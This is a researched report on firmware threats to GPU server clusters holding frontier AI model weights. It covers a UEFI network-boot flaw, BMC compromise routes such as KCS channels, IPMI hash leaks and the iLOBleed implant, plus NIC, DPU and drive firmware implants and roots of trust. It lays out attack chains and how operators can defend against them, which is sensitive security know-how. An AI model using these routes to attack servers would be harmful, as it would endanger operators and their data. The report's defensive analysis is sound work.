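The fault is in the program that handles network boot. It copies each ICMP message it receives, which computers use to report network errors, into a 504-byte space. It does not enforce that limit properly, so a longer message overwrites the memory next to it. According to TianoCore's advisory, as summarised in 24-ore's *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit*, an attacker needs no password and can most simply stop the server from starting. Someone who knows the exact firmware build could instead run code with the processor's highest privileges, before Secure Boot has checked any part of the operating system.

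According to IlSoftware.it's *UEFI, falla nel PXE nascosta per 16 anni*, the attack works only if the firmware includes the faulty program, the server is booting over the network, and the attacker's message reaches it during that time. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, says the attacker has a few moments during start-up. A server that boots only from its own drives is not exposed.

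The message can in principle come from anywhere, but firewalls and separate networks can block it. ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* says an attacker would in practice need to be on the local network. In a well-separated cluster, the flaw would mainly help an intruder already inside move between servers.

Causing a crash is also much easier than running chosen code. Jesse Michael of Eclypsium explains in TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* that to run code, attackers have to get particular memory addresses right, so they must adapt the attack to each model, firmware version and configuration.

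Nobody has published a full list of affected servers. Intel said it knew of no affected commercial product among those it still supports. Its reference code omits the component, but makers of boards for Intel processors may include it, so a GPU server with Intel processors could still be affected. Arm, whose processor designs some servers use, said the flaw did not directly apply to its products.

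The people who found the flaw had agreed to keep it private until January 2027 so that manufacturers could prepare updates. But in September 2026, AMI published a proposed fix on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, which revealed where the error was. TianoCore adopted the fix on 15 October and issued its advisory a week later, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. At the end of October, TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported no known attacks, though skilled attackers could now study the fix.

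Owners need only a firmware update and don't have to revoke any signatures. The update has to pass from TianoCore to the firmware suppliers, then to the server makers, then to the owners. Binarly said of an earlier flaw in shared code that a fix usually takes six to eight months from the report, and sometimes more than a year. Until the update arrives, owners can turn off network boot where they don't need it.

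In January 2024, Quarkslab had published PixieFail, a set of nine similar flaws in EDK II's network code. CERT/CC said attackers could exploit them only if network boot was on. Several projects then tested the code with large numbers of malformed inputs but evidently missed this error. A top-tier attacker could plausibly find such a flaw before the public does, although there is no evidence that this happened here.

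### Running once and staying in flash

Code that enters through CVE-2026-97631 runs in memory and disappears at the next restart. Infobae and ServerNews both describe it as running only once. The flaw itself remains until the owner updates the firmware. TechRadar writes that reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk would not help, which is true of the flaw and would be true of an implant in flash, but is not true of the attacker's code.

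An attacker who used the flaw to run code just once could still install something permanent. The easiest place would be the disk, but a bootkit there would have to get past Secure Boot at the next start. Writing to the flash chip would be harder on a well-configured server, because the firmware should have locked the chip before network boot begins, and high privileges on the processor do not necessarily undo that lock. An attacker who wanted a firmware implant would therefore usually need another weakness.

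On a network-booted cluster, an attacker might not need an implant on every machine. One compromised computer on the boot network could attack the others each time they restarted. The operator would find no malicious code in the other machines' flash chips or on their disks, and rebuilding those machines would not end the attack. The attacker would need a reliable exploit, and the first computer would have to remain compromised.

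The TPM's record might not reveal the intrusion either. IlSoftware.it notes that the faulty program is a legitimate part of the firmware, so its fingerprint looks normal even when a malicious message has changed what it does. HD Moore, a security researcher at Dragos, warns that an attacker could act while the server still has access to keys in the TPM and use them to decrypt the disk. An attacker who wants model weights might gain more from running code once at that point than from staying on the server for months.

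### Thousands of identical servers

None of the four stages requires Windows, so the second premise is probably true of host firmware. However, no published case shows all four working on a current Linux server. The remaining obstacle is the effort needed to fit an implant to particular machines, which changes considerably in a large cluster.

If a team needs a month to adapt an implant to one combination of board, firmware version and settings, it would need 50 months to cover an office with 50 combinations, but only two months to cover a cluster of 5,000 servers with two combinations. Michael's point about adapting an attack to each configuration is therefore much less reassuring for a uniform cluster than for a varied collection of computers.

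The attacker also has to test the implant. NVIDIA sells the DGX B300, so a state could probably obtain one, directly or through a front company, and test the implant on it without alerting the target. Boards that a cloud company designs for its own use would be harder to get. The attacker would still need to know the target's firmware version and settings, which might require an earlier intrusion or an insider.

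Even if the servers are uniform, a state might not infect all of them, because each installation risks a failure. If an implant stopped one server in a thousand from starting, installing it on all 5,000 would cause about five unexplained failures. Installing it on eight, perhaps enough to hold one copy of a large model, would have less than a 1% chance of causing any failures. But the attacker would have to know which eight servers held the model, and operators may move models between servers.

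Defenders gain from identical machines too. They can work out once what the firmware should contain and compare every server against it, so a lone altered machine should stand out if they have a trustworthy way to read its chip. They can also test a firmware update once and install it everywhere. If the update breaks the implant, it does so across the whole cluster, and the attacker has to adapt the implant again. But Binarly reports often seeing business networks where nobody updates a device's firmware after installing the device.

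## The management controller as a way into the server

An implant in a server's UEFI firmware has to survive the handover to Linux, but one in the BMC does not, because the BMC runs its own operating system, often a small version of Linux. Desktops rarely have a BMC, so the implants found on Windows computers are a poor guide to this route.

### What a BMC login allows

An administrator account on a BMC gives roughly the powers of a technician standing at the server. In his Black Hat talk *Lights Out* (2026), HD Moore, co-founder of the network security company runZero, lists the host's serial console, a text connection to the operating system, in addition to the remote controls described in NVIDIA's manual. A BMC can often change UEFI settings too. In the Eclypsium podcast episode *BTS #54* (2025), company researcher Vlad Babkin points out that an intruder with an administrator account could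 turn Secure Boot off. The intruder could then start the server from another disk image and alter the installed system, without needing any flaw in Secure Boot.

On Dell servers, the BMC also supplies disk volumes at start-up, and the host runs code from them before any operating system loads. Dell designed it to work this way, but an attacker who controls the BMC can choose what the volumes contain.

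None of this gives the intruder direct access to the weights. To start the server from other media, the intruder has to restart it, which clears the weights from memory and interrupts a service that somebody is probably monitoring. The intruder can then read the drives, except any encrypted with a key they don't have. Some servers release the disk key only if the TPM's record matches an expected value, and turning off Secure Boot would normally change that record. A restart is therefore more useful for planting code that waits until the operator reloads the weights.

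### From the host to the BMC

Linux and the BMC exchange commands through channels inside the server. A common one is KCS (Keyboard Controller Style), which a program running as root can use without a BMC password. On OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, Moore found that every command arriving this way gets administrator rights unless the operator has turned on a filter. Without the filter, root on the host is enough to create a BMC account, change a password or start a firmware update. HPE's BMCs, which it calls iLO (Integrated Lights-Out), have a similar channel.

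Some BMC chips also expose their own memory to the host. ASPEED makes the chips in many BMCs, and two of its older models, the AST2400 and AST2500, ship with four such connections switched on. Researchers published this flaw in January 2019 under the name Pantsdown. It lets root on the host change the BMC's running software, or rewrite its flash chip without the normal update process. BMC firmware can switch the connections off, but manufacturers went on shipping affected machines for years. In the DEF CON version of his talk *Lights Out*, Moore adds the newer AST2600 to the affected chips.

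An attacker with root on a GPU server can usually already access the weights it holds. Compromising the server's management controller (BMC) lets the attacker keep access after the operator reinstalls Linux. It may also let them reach other servers, which matters if the model is spread over many machines.

### From the BMC to host memory

A BMC that could read the host's memory could copy weights or keys without running any program in Linux. In 2019, researchers at Airbus used a BMC, the HPE iLO 4, to read the encryption keys of the destructive malware NotPetya from the memory of a server it had locked. Nicolas Iooss showed similar access from a Dell BMC the same year.

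What the BMC can reach depends on its chip.

| BMC chip | Access to host memory, according to Moore | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| HPE iLO 4 | Reading and writing, demonstrated | Full access needs HPE's driver on the host |
| ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500 | The first 4 gigabytes only; work in progress | The IOMMU |
| ASPEED AST2600 | Writing to any address, but not reading | The BMC cannot easily start its own DMA transfers |

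The DGX B300 has 2 terabytes of host memory, so a BMC limited to the first 4 gigabytes could read about 0.2% of it. That range is far too small to contain a large model, but it might include part of the Linux kernel. Write access alone could also be enough if the attacker can change code that the host's processors will run, because that code can read everything else.

The IOMMU can block these transfers, but it gives less protection if the BMC can also change the host's settings. Moore describes a way to make the host start with the IOMMU off on some Supermicro boards, which again requires a restart. An operator might catch this by checking the IOMMU setting at every start from something other than the BMC.

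Moore's spoken claims went further than his slides. The journalist Sean Michael Kerner quotes him as saying that on most IPMI devices an attacker can now go from no access to taking over the boot process and then the host's operating system. In his Black Hat slides, Moore was more cautious about the last steps, writing "firmware is tough, host more-so". Both can be true, since taking over a host by controlling how it starts is much easier than reading the memory of a host that is already running. Only reading the memory would let an attacker copy weights from a working server without disturbing it.

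### iLOBleed

Attackers have put an implant in a BMC at least once. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant it had found in the iLO 4 firmware of HPE Gen8 and Gen9 servers. Attackers had been using it since about 2020.

iLOBleed survived even firmware updates, by faking them. When an administrator tried to install a new version, the implant blocked the installation, displayed the usual progress and wrote log entries recording a success. It then reported the new version number. Amnpardaz noticed that the login page still had the old version's design.

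The attackers used iLOBleed to wipe the servers' disks and set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, so a victim who restored a server would lose the data again. Amnpardaz thought the cost of developing such a tool pointed to a well-resourced group, but found it odd that anyone would use it to destroy data, which draws attention. Nobody has publicly established who wrote iLOBleed. The case is therefore good evidence that BMC implants work in practice, but much weaker evidence that states use them.

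HPE and Eclypsium disagreed about the risk to newer models. In its notice, HPE linked the attack to flaws it had fixed in 2017 and treated Gen10 servers, which have a hardware root of trust, as unaffected. Eclypsium warned that attackers could reinstall an older version of the firmware and exploit its flaws. An older version still has HPE's genuine signature, so a signature check alone would accept it. HPE was probably right about this implant, but Eclypsium's warning applies to what an attacker could do next if the owner doesn't block downgrades. Moore's 2026 work supports the warning in general, since his method for running code on a BMC includes forcing a downgrade where necessary.

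An attacker may not need to alter the firmware. Moore found that several generations of one manufacturer's BMCs let an administrator restore a configuration file containing a program, which the BMC would then run as root at every start. The file needed no signature, and a reset did not remove it. A check that covers only the firmware would miss such a program. Researchers have separately found ways past Supermicro's firmware signature checks.

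### The first BMC flaw on CISA's list

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws when it has evidence that attackers have used them. According to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*, CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware, on 25 June 2025. Eclypsium's podcast calls this the first BMC flaw on the list. Attackers had used BMC flaws before, though; Moore's history includes the 2018 JungleSec ransomware campaign.

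MegaRAC can accept requests from the server's own host without a password, and the flaw lets an attacker on the network make a request appear to come from that host. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that the attacker could then create an administrator account. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and resembles one that AMI fixed in 2023.

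The flaw also affects GPU servers. Eclypsium confirmed it on a physical HPE Cray XD670, which has eight NVIDIA GPUs. Eclypsium also found it in an ASUS server's firmware by emulation and in an ASRock Rack device's firmware by reading the code. More than a dozen manufacturers use AMI's software, so other manufacturers' machines were probably affected too. A search of the internet found roughly 1,000 exposed machines that might be vulnerable.

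AMI released a fix to manufacturers, which then had to build it into their own updates. Owners cannot easily tell whether a machine has the fix, because each manufacturer numbers its versions differently. Babkin says the only precise test is to try the attack.

The new account gives the attacker access to the BMC's web interface but does not by itself let them run programs on the BMC. Other flaws could let them do so. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 flaws in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. According to Babkin, these flaws were also in MegaRAC, and an attacker could combine them with CVE-2024-54085.

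Very little is known about how attackers used the flaw. Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published the flaw. Its staff said a week after CISA's listing that they had no evidence pointing to any group or country, and one of them regretted having no account of what the attackers did once inside. The listing is evidence that somebody exploited the flaw, but not that a state did or that anyone installed an implant.

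Babkin offered two explanations for why no BMC flaw had joined the list sooner. Attackers may have trouble reaching BMCs, which organisations with many servers usually keep off ordinary networks, or earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. The second explanation resembles the problem with UEFI implants, since few owners run anything that could detect an intruder on a BMC.

### Password hashes that anyone can request

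Many BMCs have an older weakness that no update can fully remove. IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, is a standard for sending commands to BMCs, and version 2.0 dates from 2004. During login, the BMC sends a code before the other side has proved that it has the password:

code = HMAC(password, session values)

During an IPMI 2.0 login, the BMC sends the requester an HMAC, a hash that uses the password as its secret key. The requester has all the other inputs to the hash, so an attacker can try passwords on other computers until one produces the same result, and the BMC records no failed logins. The standard requires this exchange, so every BMC that follows IPMI 2.0 has the problem, which the security researcher Dan Farmer publicised in 2013. The best remedies are to turn IPMI off or use a password too long to guess.

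In July 2026, the Israeli security company Lava published a study of BMCs exposed to the internet. Using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, it found 36,872 that answered IPMI requests on 6 May. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), 24,650 of them sent a password hash to a requester who had not logged in. Lava judged about a third of the hashes recoverable because the password was either on a public list or in a predictable factory format.

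Some of the machines belonged to companies that rent out GPUs. Lava tested two servers at an American provider whose policy allows such tests. Both still had passwords in Supermicro's factory format of ten random capital letters. That format allows about 141 trillion passwords, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Twenty random letters would take the same GPUs 141 trillion hours. The provider fixed the exposure, and Supermicro said it would consider a stronger default for future hardware.

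Lava also found a ransom note on the login page of an HPE iLO 4. Whoever left it had evidently gained access to that BMC, but nobody has confirmed that they encrypted any data.

Two servers are too few to estimate how often GPU providers make this mistake. Lava's method also finds only BMCs left on the public internet, and a careful developer would have none there. The study is therefore better evidence that the mistake happens on current GPU infrastructure than of how exposed frontier weights are.

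### Moore's measurements

Moore studied both the software and its exposure. Over about a month, with help from AI models, he examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and tested some of the results on nine physical servers. He confirmed 123 flaws and rated 9 of them critical and 14 high. Most require a valid login. The exceptions are four chains of flaws in three vendors' software that give an attacker with no password administrator rights.

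He then estimated the share of management devices that an attacker could easily break into. The figures he gave at DEF CON rose from 12% before his findings to 30% after them on internal networks, and from 8% to 21% on the internet. The internal figures come from an anonymised sample of runZero customers' networks. Those networks may not resemble an AI developer's, and a few large customers could heavily influence the figures.

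The published totals vary mainly because they measure different things. At Black Hat, Moore counted only break-ins that need no password, and his figures rose from 8.3% to 29.2% internally and from 2.0% to 22.9% on the internet. At DEF CON he included default and weak passwords, which explains why his starting figures were higher there. It doesn't explain why his later internet figure was lower than at Black Hat, so the two talks probably also used slightly different data or rules.

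The counts of leaked hashes agree better than the percentages suggest.

| Measurement | Devices sending a hash | Devices counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, internet | 24,650 | 36,872 answering IPMI | 67% |
| Moore, one internet scan | 24,129 | 40,634 answering IPMI | 59% |
| Moore, all internet devices | 23,288 | 125,430 of every kind | 19% |
| Moore, internal networks | 61,817 | 130,448 of every kind | 47% |

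The three internet counts of leaking devices are within 6% of one another. The percentages differ because Moore's broadest total includes decoys that researchers put online to attract attackers, as well as devices that don't answer IPMI, such as power strips. Decoys made up 22% of the devices in his internet scan. Leaving them out would raise the 22.9% to about 29%, almost the same as on internal networks. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives another total, 86,000 BMCs on the internet.

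Before the new findings, easy break-ins were about four times as common on internal networks as on the internet according to the Black Hat figures, and one and a half times as common according to the DEF CON figures. Moore attributes this to survivor bias, since the easiest targets on the internet don't last. The difference is a warning for operators who have relied on a private network to protect old or badly configured BMCs.

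### The OpenBMC flaws

Moore found a flaw in OpenBMC, whose code many manufacturers share. A malformed login request could make the BMC check the requester against a default key in the public source code instead of the account's password, so an attacker could log in as any user. Kerner lists Supermicro's newest generation, Intel, Google and NVIDIA's BlueField among the users of OpenBMC. BlueField is NVIDIA's line of DPUs, the type of card that connects a DGX B300 to its storage and management networks.

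Some products that use OpenBMC may not be open to attack, because large operators often modify the code and some of them turn off the part that handles IPMI, where the flaw is.

runZero withheld the technical details in August while manufacturers worked on fixes. It named eight affected BMC product lines, including those of HPE, Dell and AMI, and advised owners to watch for updates and restrict access meanwhile. On 15 September it published the OpenBMC flaws, which todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, an article on runZero's blog, classes as critical.

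Each manufacturer releases its own fixes for OpenBMC. IBM's *Security Bulletin* covers a milder flaw, which let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators, and offers new firmware only for IBM's own Power servers. GPU cloud companies also look for BMC flaws. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the red team at CoreWeave, one of the largest, with finding a flaw that let a BMC administrator run unintended commands on the BMC.

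### What an isolated management network stops

A well-run AI laboratory would not put its BMCs on the internet or let office computers connect to them. This isolation blocks everything in Lava's study and the simplest uses of CVE-2024-54085 and the OpenBMC flaw, but some attacks begin on the protected side.

| Where the attack begins | What the attacker needs first | Does isolation stop it? |
|---|---|---|
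| The internet or an office network | A flaw or a password | Yes, if no BMC is reachable from there |
| An administrator's computer | Control of that computer | No, because it has legitimate access |
| The server's own host | Root | No, because the commands stay inside the server |
| Another BMC | Control of that BMC | Only if the BMCs cannot reach one another |
| A part inside the server, such as a network card | Control of its firmware | No |

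The attack from the host matters most for GPU servers because it can spread from one compromised server to many. An attacker with root could use KCS to take over the server's BMC and, by exploiting another flaw, run code on it. Babkin notes that the attacker would then be on the same management network as the other BMCs. If those BMCs had a flaw like CVE-2024-54085 or shared a password, the attacker could control how thousands of servers boot.

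Shared passwords are a particular risk because IPMI requires the BMC to store passwords in recoverable form. Supermicro encrypts them with the same key on every unit, and that key is in the public firmware, so Moore could decrypt any exported password database. Lenovo uses a different key for each board, which limits the damage to that board.

Isolation can also fail by accident. Many servers let the BMC share the host's main network port. Kerner explains that after a reset or a configuration error, a BMC may obtain an address on whatever network that port uses. On some machines, an administrator command switches the BMC between a dedicated management port and the shared port. An attacker who can send commands through KCS might be able to move the BMC onto the production network deliberately.

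Operators can close most of these routes. Moore recommends turning IPMI off in favour of Redfish, the newer management interface, and disabling KCS. He also advises giving each BMC its own username and password and, where possible, its own network segment, so that one compromised BMC cannot attack the next. Redfish has had serious flaws, including CVE-2024-54085, so these steps reduce the number of ways in but do not eliminate them. Disabling the host channels can also break some monitoring and management tools that depend on them.

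If a laboratory does all this, the BMC is no longer an easy way in. A top-tier attacker would first need a foothold elsewhere, such as an administrator's computer, and probably an unpublished flaw. An operation with years to prepare could obtain either, but each takes more resources and adds a chance of discovery.

### Servers that pass between tenants

Some cloud companies rent out bare-metal servers, where the customer gets a whole physical machine instead of a share of one. The customer has root on the host from the start, so an attacker can rent a server and try the host's channels to the BMC without breaking in. A malicious customer could alter the BMC, return the server and wait for the next tenant.

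In 2019, Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware, and created an extra BMC account. After returning the server, it rented the same machine again. The account was gone, but the altered firmware was still there. Eclypsium named the problem Cloudborne. IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware of every server before passing it to another customer.

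Rewriting the firmware helps only if the new firmware is actually written to the chip. The iLOBleed implant faked firmware updates, so a provider that sends new firmware through a compromised BMC and trusts the version number it reports could be deceived in the same way. The provider needs a method that doesn't depend on the BMC's current software, such as a hardware root of trust or equipment that writes to the flash chip directly.

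Providers can also disable KCS on rented machines, but customers may still be able to reach the BMC through the provider's own management software. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, an open-source program that prepares bare-metal servers for customers. The flaw let a user with permission to deploy a server send commands to its BMC. Ironic delivered the commands, so disabling KCS would not have blocked them. OpenStack has released corrected versions.

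An attacker usually cannot choose who rents a server next, but may still reach a particular AI developer by implanting several servers. Suppose the attacker implants 10 servers in a pool of 5,000, and the developer later rents 1,000 from the pool at random. Each implanted server has a 20% chance of being among them, so the chance that the developer gets at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This assumes that every implant survives the provider's cleaning. If the developer instead rents a newly built cluster for its sole use, no previous tenant could have implanted the servers, but the people who made, shipped or installed them could have.

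## Firmware in GPUs, network cards and drives

The BMC controls a server but rarely handles the weights. GPUs, network cards and drives hold or carry them, so an implant in one of these might copy weights without changing anything on the host. NVIDIA issues the firmware for everything on the GPU tray, so it presumably signs that firmware too.

| Component | Firmware | Signer | What it can reach | How an operator can check it |
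|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Start-up code on the board, plus code that the Linux driver supplies at each start | NVIDIA | Weights in its own memory; host memory by DMA | Attestation, where the operator uses it |
| GPU-tray management controller | A small operating system, much like a BMC's | Presumably NVIDIA | No known direct path to weights; it manages the GPUs | Mainly the version number it reports |
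| Network card or DPU | Card firmware; a DPU adds its own Linux system and BMC | NVIDIA for the firmware | Unencrypted weights in transit; GPU or host memory by DMA | Attestation; an administrator can also inspect a DPU's Linux |
| Switch chip | Control firmware | Presumably NVIDIA | Data passing between GPUs | Mainly the version number it reports |
| Solid-state drive (SSD) | Controller firmware | Drive maker | Stored weights, unless software encrypted them first; host memory by DMA | Attestation on newer models |

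Strict IOMMU limits make the DMA routes much less useful to an attacker. The switch chips usually carry intermediate results while the weights stay on the GPUs. But in some training methods, each GPU keeps a slice of the weights and sends it to the others when needed, so all the weights cross the switches.

### The Equation Group's disk firmware

Hard disks provide the best precedent for a state implant in a component. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a module that rewrote drive firmware, in two versions apparently compiled in 2010 and 2013. The earlier version worked on six categories of drive and the later one on twelve, which covered the main hard disk makers and some SSDs. Code installed this way survived reformatting and reinstallation of the operating system, and the module could store data in a hidden area of the disk.

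Slides from Boston University connect the module to IRATEMONK, an entry in the same leaked NSA catalogue that lists the Dell and HP server implants. IRATEMONK altered a drive's firmware so that the computer received the attacker's code in place of the first program on the disk. A server with Secure Boot on would reject that code unless it had an accepted signature, so substituting it would not be enough by itself.

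Researchers have published the installer but not the implant. In *Drive Firmware Security*, the pseudonymous analyst trulycrisp took apart the earlier version of the installer and tested it on a Western Digital disk made in 2010. The program carried out single operations on the drive, while most of the logic ran on the operators' server. The program's hidden storage for stolen data held at most about 34 megabytes. One terabyte of weights is about 30,000 times larger, so this storage would suit passwords and encryption keys much better than a model. An implant written for a modern SSD might be able to reserve more space.

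Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the Equation Group and saw many of the infections on servers, but it found the disk module on only a few machines. The group probably kept it for its most valuable targets, and a frontier AI developer could well be one. The 2010 compile date, if genuine, means the module existed for about five years before anyone publicly described it.

### Drive signing since 2015

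Kaspersky explained at the time that an owner could not verify a drive's firmware from the computer, because the check relied on that same firmware. Replacing a suspect drive was easier and cheaper than trying to clean it.

Drive makers now sign their firmware much more widely. The Equation Group's later module could rewrite the firmware on two of Micron's SSD lines. A current Micron brochure cites the Equation case as an example of the threat and lists signed firmware and secure boot for all 11 SSD models it covers. Western Digital was another target. Sandisk's *Protect Your Drive* describes drives that accept only firmware with a Western Digital signature and check it every time they start. The company uses different keys for different customers, which limits what a thief could do with one stolen key.

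A signature check also has to reject old firmware with known flaws. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, requires server components to be able to revoke firmware they previously accepted. SANBlaze offers a test for this on SSDs, which checks that a drive running firmware signed with a new key refuses firmware signed with the old one.

Attestation partly answers Kaspersky's complaint. Solidigm provides it on its SSDs from the D7-PS1xxx series onwards. The operator asks the drive for signed hashes of its firmware and compares them with reference values signed by Solidigm. Six of the seven data-centre models in Micron's brochure also offer attestation. The operator can trust the result only if the main firmware cannot interfere with the part of the drive that produces and signs the hashes. Solidigm's reference values may also leave out settings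 that differ between drives, so a match does not confirm every setting.

The Equation Group's module would probably fail on a drive with these protections, but a state with physical access might still get past them. In a talk on SSD security, Gupta (2025) says designers must guard against glitching, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply or another input to make the chip skip a step such as a signature check. Glitching generally requires physical access to the drive, so it is better suited to an attacker who can intercept a delivery than to one working remotely.

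Eclypsium's *Applying Zero Trust in the Supply Chain to Prevent DMA Attacks* (2021) warns that malicious SSD firmware could use DMA to take control of the whole machine, though strict IOMMU limits should prevent that. The CHIPS Alliance describes a design for protecting stored data, L.O.C.K., that keeps encryption keys out of reach of the drive's firmware. Google and Microsoft have committed to it for their storage products. L.O.C.K. should stop an implant from saving a key for later, but not necessarily from reading data while the drive is unlocked. Encrypting the weights in software before they reach the drive avoids this problem.

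### Network cards

The most serious recent flaws in these components are in network cards. *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) and *CVE-2025-23350* (2026), both published on 1 July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describe similar flaws in NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs and its ConnectX cards, the product line that links a DGX B300 to other servers. Either flaw could let a local user run code on the card. The user needs only a virtual function, a share of the card that a virtual machine can use as if it were a separate device.

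A cloud company may give a virtual function to a customer who has no control over the physical server. That customer could then run code on hardware beneath everyone else's virtual machines. NVIDIA gave CVE-2025-23351 a severity score of 9 out of 10 and rated its possible effects as extending beyond the card, according to the entry reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026). On a cluster that only one developer uses, an attacker would first have to break into a machine that has a virtual function.

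NVIDIA disclosed another flaw with a score of 9.0 later that month. It affects the part of BlueField-3 that imitates a standard virtual network card. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* says an attacker could run code by writing to memory locations of their choice. According to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026), patches came out on 28 July.

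Earlier flaws required more access or let an attacker do less. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes a flaw in the management interface of both product lines that let an attacker with high privileges execute code. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists another that let an attacker with local access change a BlueField's configuration. When NVIDIA fixed it in September 2025, heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* said there were no reports of attacks.

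An attacker who can run code on a card cannot necessarily install an implant there. These descriptions include no claim that an attacker could replace the signed firmware, so a card should load a clean copy when it is powered off and on again. But GPU servers often run for weeks, and restarting Linux does not necessarily restart the card. A thief might need access only for the few minutes when a server loads its weights through that card.

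An attacker could also persist on a DPU without defeating the firmware signature, because the card runs its own Linux system. Malware there would survive a reinstallation of the host, so the operator would have to rebuild the DPU separately. NVIDIA's *LTS Releases* lists separate versions for the card's firmware and its BMC, and the OpenBMC login flaw may also affect that BMC.

Fixes can arrive slowly. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) supplied ConnectX updates for CVE-2025-23299 in March 2026, more than four months after the vulnerability was published. Dell does not supply the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 updates, so owners of its servers have to get them from NVIDIA. An operator who installs only the server maker's updates could miss them.

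### The controller and switches on the GPU tray

NVIDIA sells its eight-GPU tray to other server makers as HGX. The tray's management controller, the HMC, manages the GPUs roughly as the BMC manages the whole server. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes a flaw in trays from the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. The flaw let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC. NVIDIA said this could lead to code execution and data tampering. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists firmware 1.6.0 as the first fixed version.

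A flaw with almost the same description appeared in September 2025 on newer systems, including the B300. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) scores it 6.7, compared with 8.1 for the Hopper flaw. The attacker needs the same access in both cases, and the later score is lower mainly because it is based on the assumption that the damage is confined to the controller.

On a poorly configured server, an attacker with root on the host could create a BMC account through KCS, then use it to exploit these flaws and take over the HMC. Linux and the BMC's ordinary tools would not detect malicious code there. The code would have no known way to read the weights, and the GPUs would still check the signatures on their own firmware. The attacker could hide in the HMC and disrupt the GPUs, which is more useful for sabotage than for theft.

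Less public information is available about the switch chips. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) includes switch patches, but they are for the operating systems of NVIDIA's standalone network switches, not the chips on the GPU tray.

### Implants in GPU firmware

trulycrisp names drives, UEFI firmware and BMCs as the few kinds of component in which researchers have found implants in real use. GPUs are not on that list, and none of the implants described so far was in one. The list covers real attacks only, so it does not settle whether anyone has demonstrated a persistent implant on a data-centre GPU in a laboratory.

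NVIDIA has disclosed at least one flaw in the start-up firmware of Hopper GPUs, CVE-2024-0141, which the UAE Cyber Security Council describes alongside the HMC flaw. A cloud customer with access to a GPU could write to a register that should have been off limits, but could only make the GPU stop working. The DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer, has had more serious flaws. The UAE Cyber Security Council reports one that let a privileged user into protected areas of the Spark's main chip, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another in its system firmware that could allow code execution. The Spark is a different design, so these flaws are weak evidence about a B300, but they show that NVIDIA's low-level firmware can contain serious errors.

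Signed firmware is probably the largest obstacle to a GPU implant, for a state as well as for independent researchers. The Linux driver loads part of the firmware from the host's disk at each start, so reinstalling the host would remove a malicious copy of that part. A lasting implant would have to be in the code stored on the GPU board and pass the signature check at every start. A top-tier attacker might find a flaw in the check or steal a signing key, but money and patience alone would not be enough.

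Secret designs would hinder a state much less. Kaspersky said in 2015 that anyone rewriting disk firmware would need the maker's internal documents, and the Equation Group still did it for a dozen categories of drive. trulycrisp matched commands in the group's module to a 2006 manual for an internal Western Digital tool. A state can steal such documents, recruit an engineer who knows the design, or spend years working it out from the hardware.

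The cost of test hardware helps explain the lack of public research, but it would be much less of an obstacle for states. trulycrisp needed one old laptop disk, but someone studying a B300 needs a machine that few universities can spare, and a failed experiment may ruin a GPU. A top-tier attacker could easily afford a few servers. Export controls could make them harder for some states to buy, but renting a bare-metal server might be enough.

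Attackers may also have had little reason to try, since root on the host normally gives access to the weights without changing the GPU's firmware. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that verify for themselves which code may run, but on Blackwell this depends on a protected environment in the host's processor. Until that changes, a GPU implant would mainly offer persistence, which an attacker could get with less work from the host's firmware or a DPU.

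The lack of known GPU implants is therefore weak evidence that states cannot build them. It also barely weakens the second premise, which requires only one suitable component. Host firmware and network cards are better candidates than the GPU because compromising them doesn't require defeating the GPU's signature check.

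## What hardware roots of trust stop, and where they have failed

According to ESET, a computer with a properly configured hardware root of trust would not have started after a LoJax infection. A signature check is also the main obstacle to an implant on a GPU. The third premise is that such defences do not reliably stop or reveal implants. If they did, a developer could deal with firmware implants mostly by buying the right servers. Manufacturers use "root of trust" for several protections that do different things, so testing the premise requires specifying which one is meant.

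### Four protections

The usual reference is SP 800-193, a set of guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The public draft, by Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, set out three principles, which NIST kept in the final version of May 2018. Protection prevents unauthorised changes to firmware and its important settings. Detection finds changes that happen anyway, and recovery restores a good copy. Engineers use more specific terms for what a server does:

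- Verified boot checks each piece of firmware before running it, and does not run a piece that fails.
- Measured boot records a hash of each piece, usually in a TPM, and runs the piece whatever the hash is.
- Attestation sends a signed copy of that record to another machine, which compares it with the values it expects.
- Recovery replaces altered firmware with a good copy.

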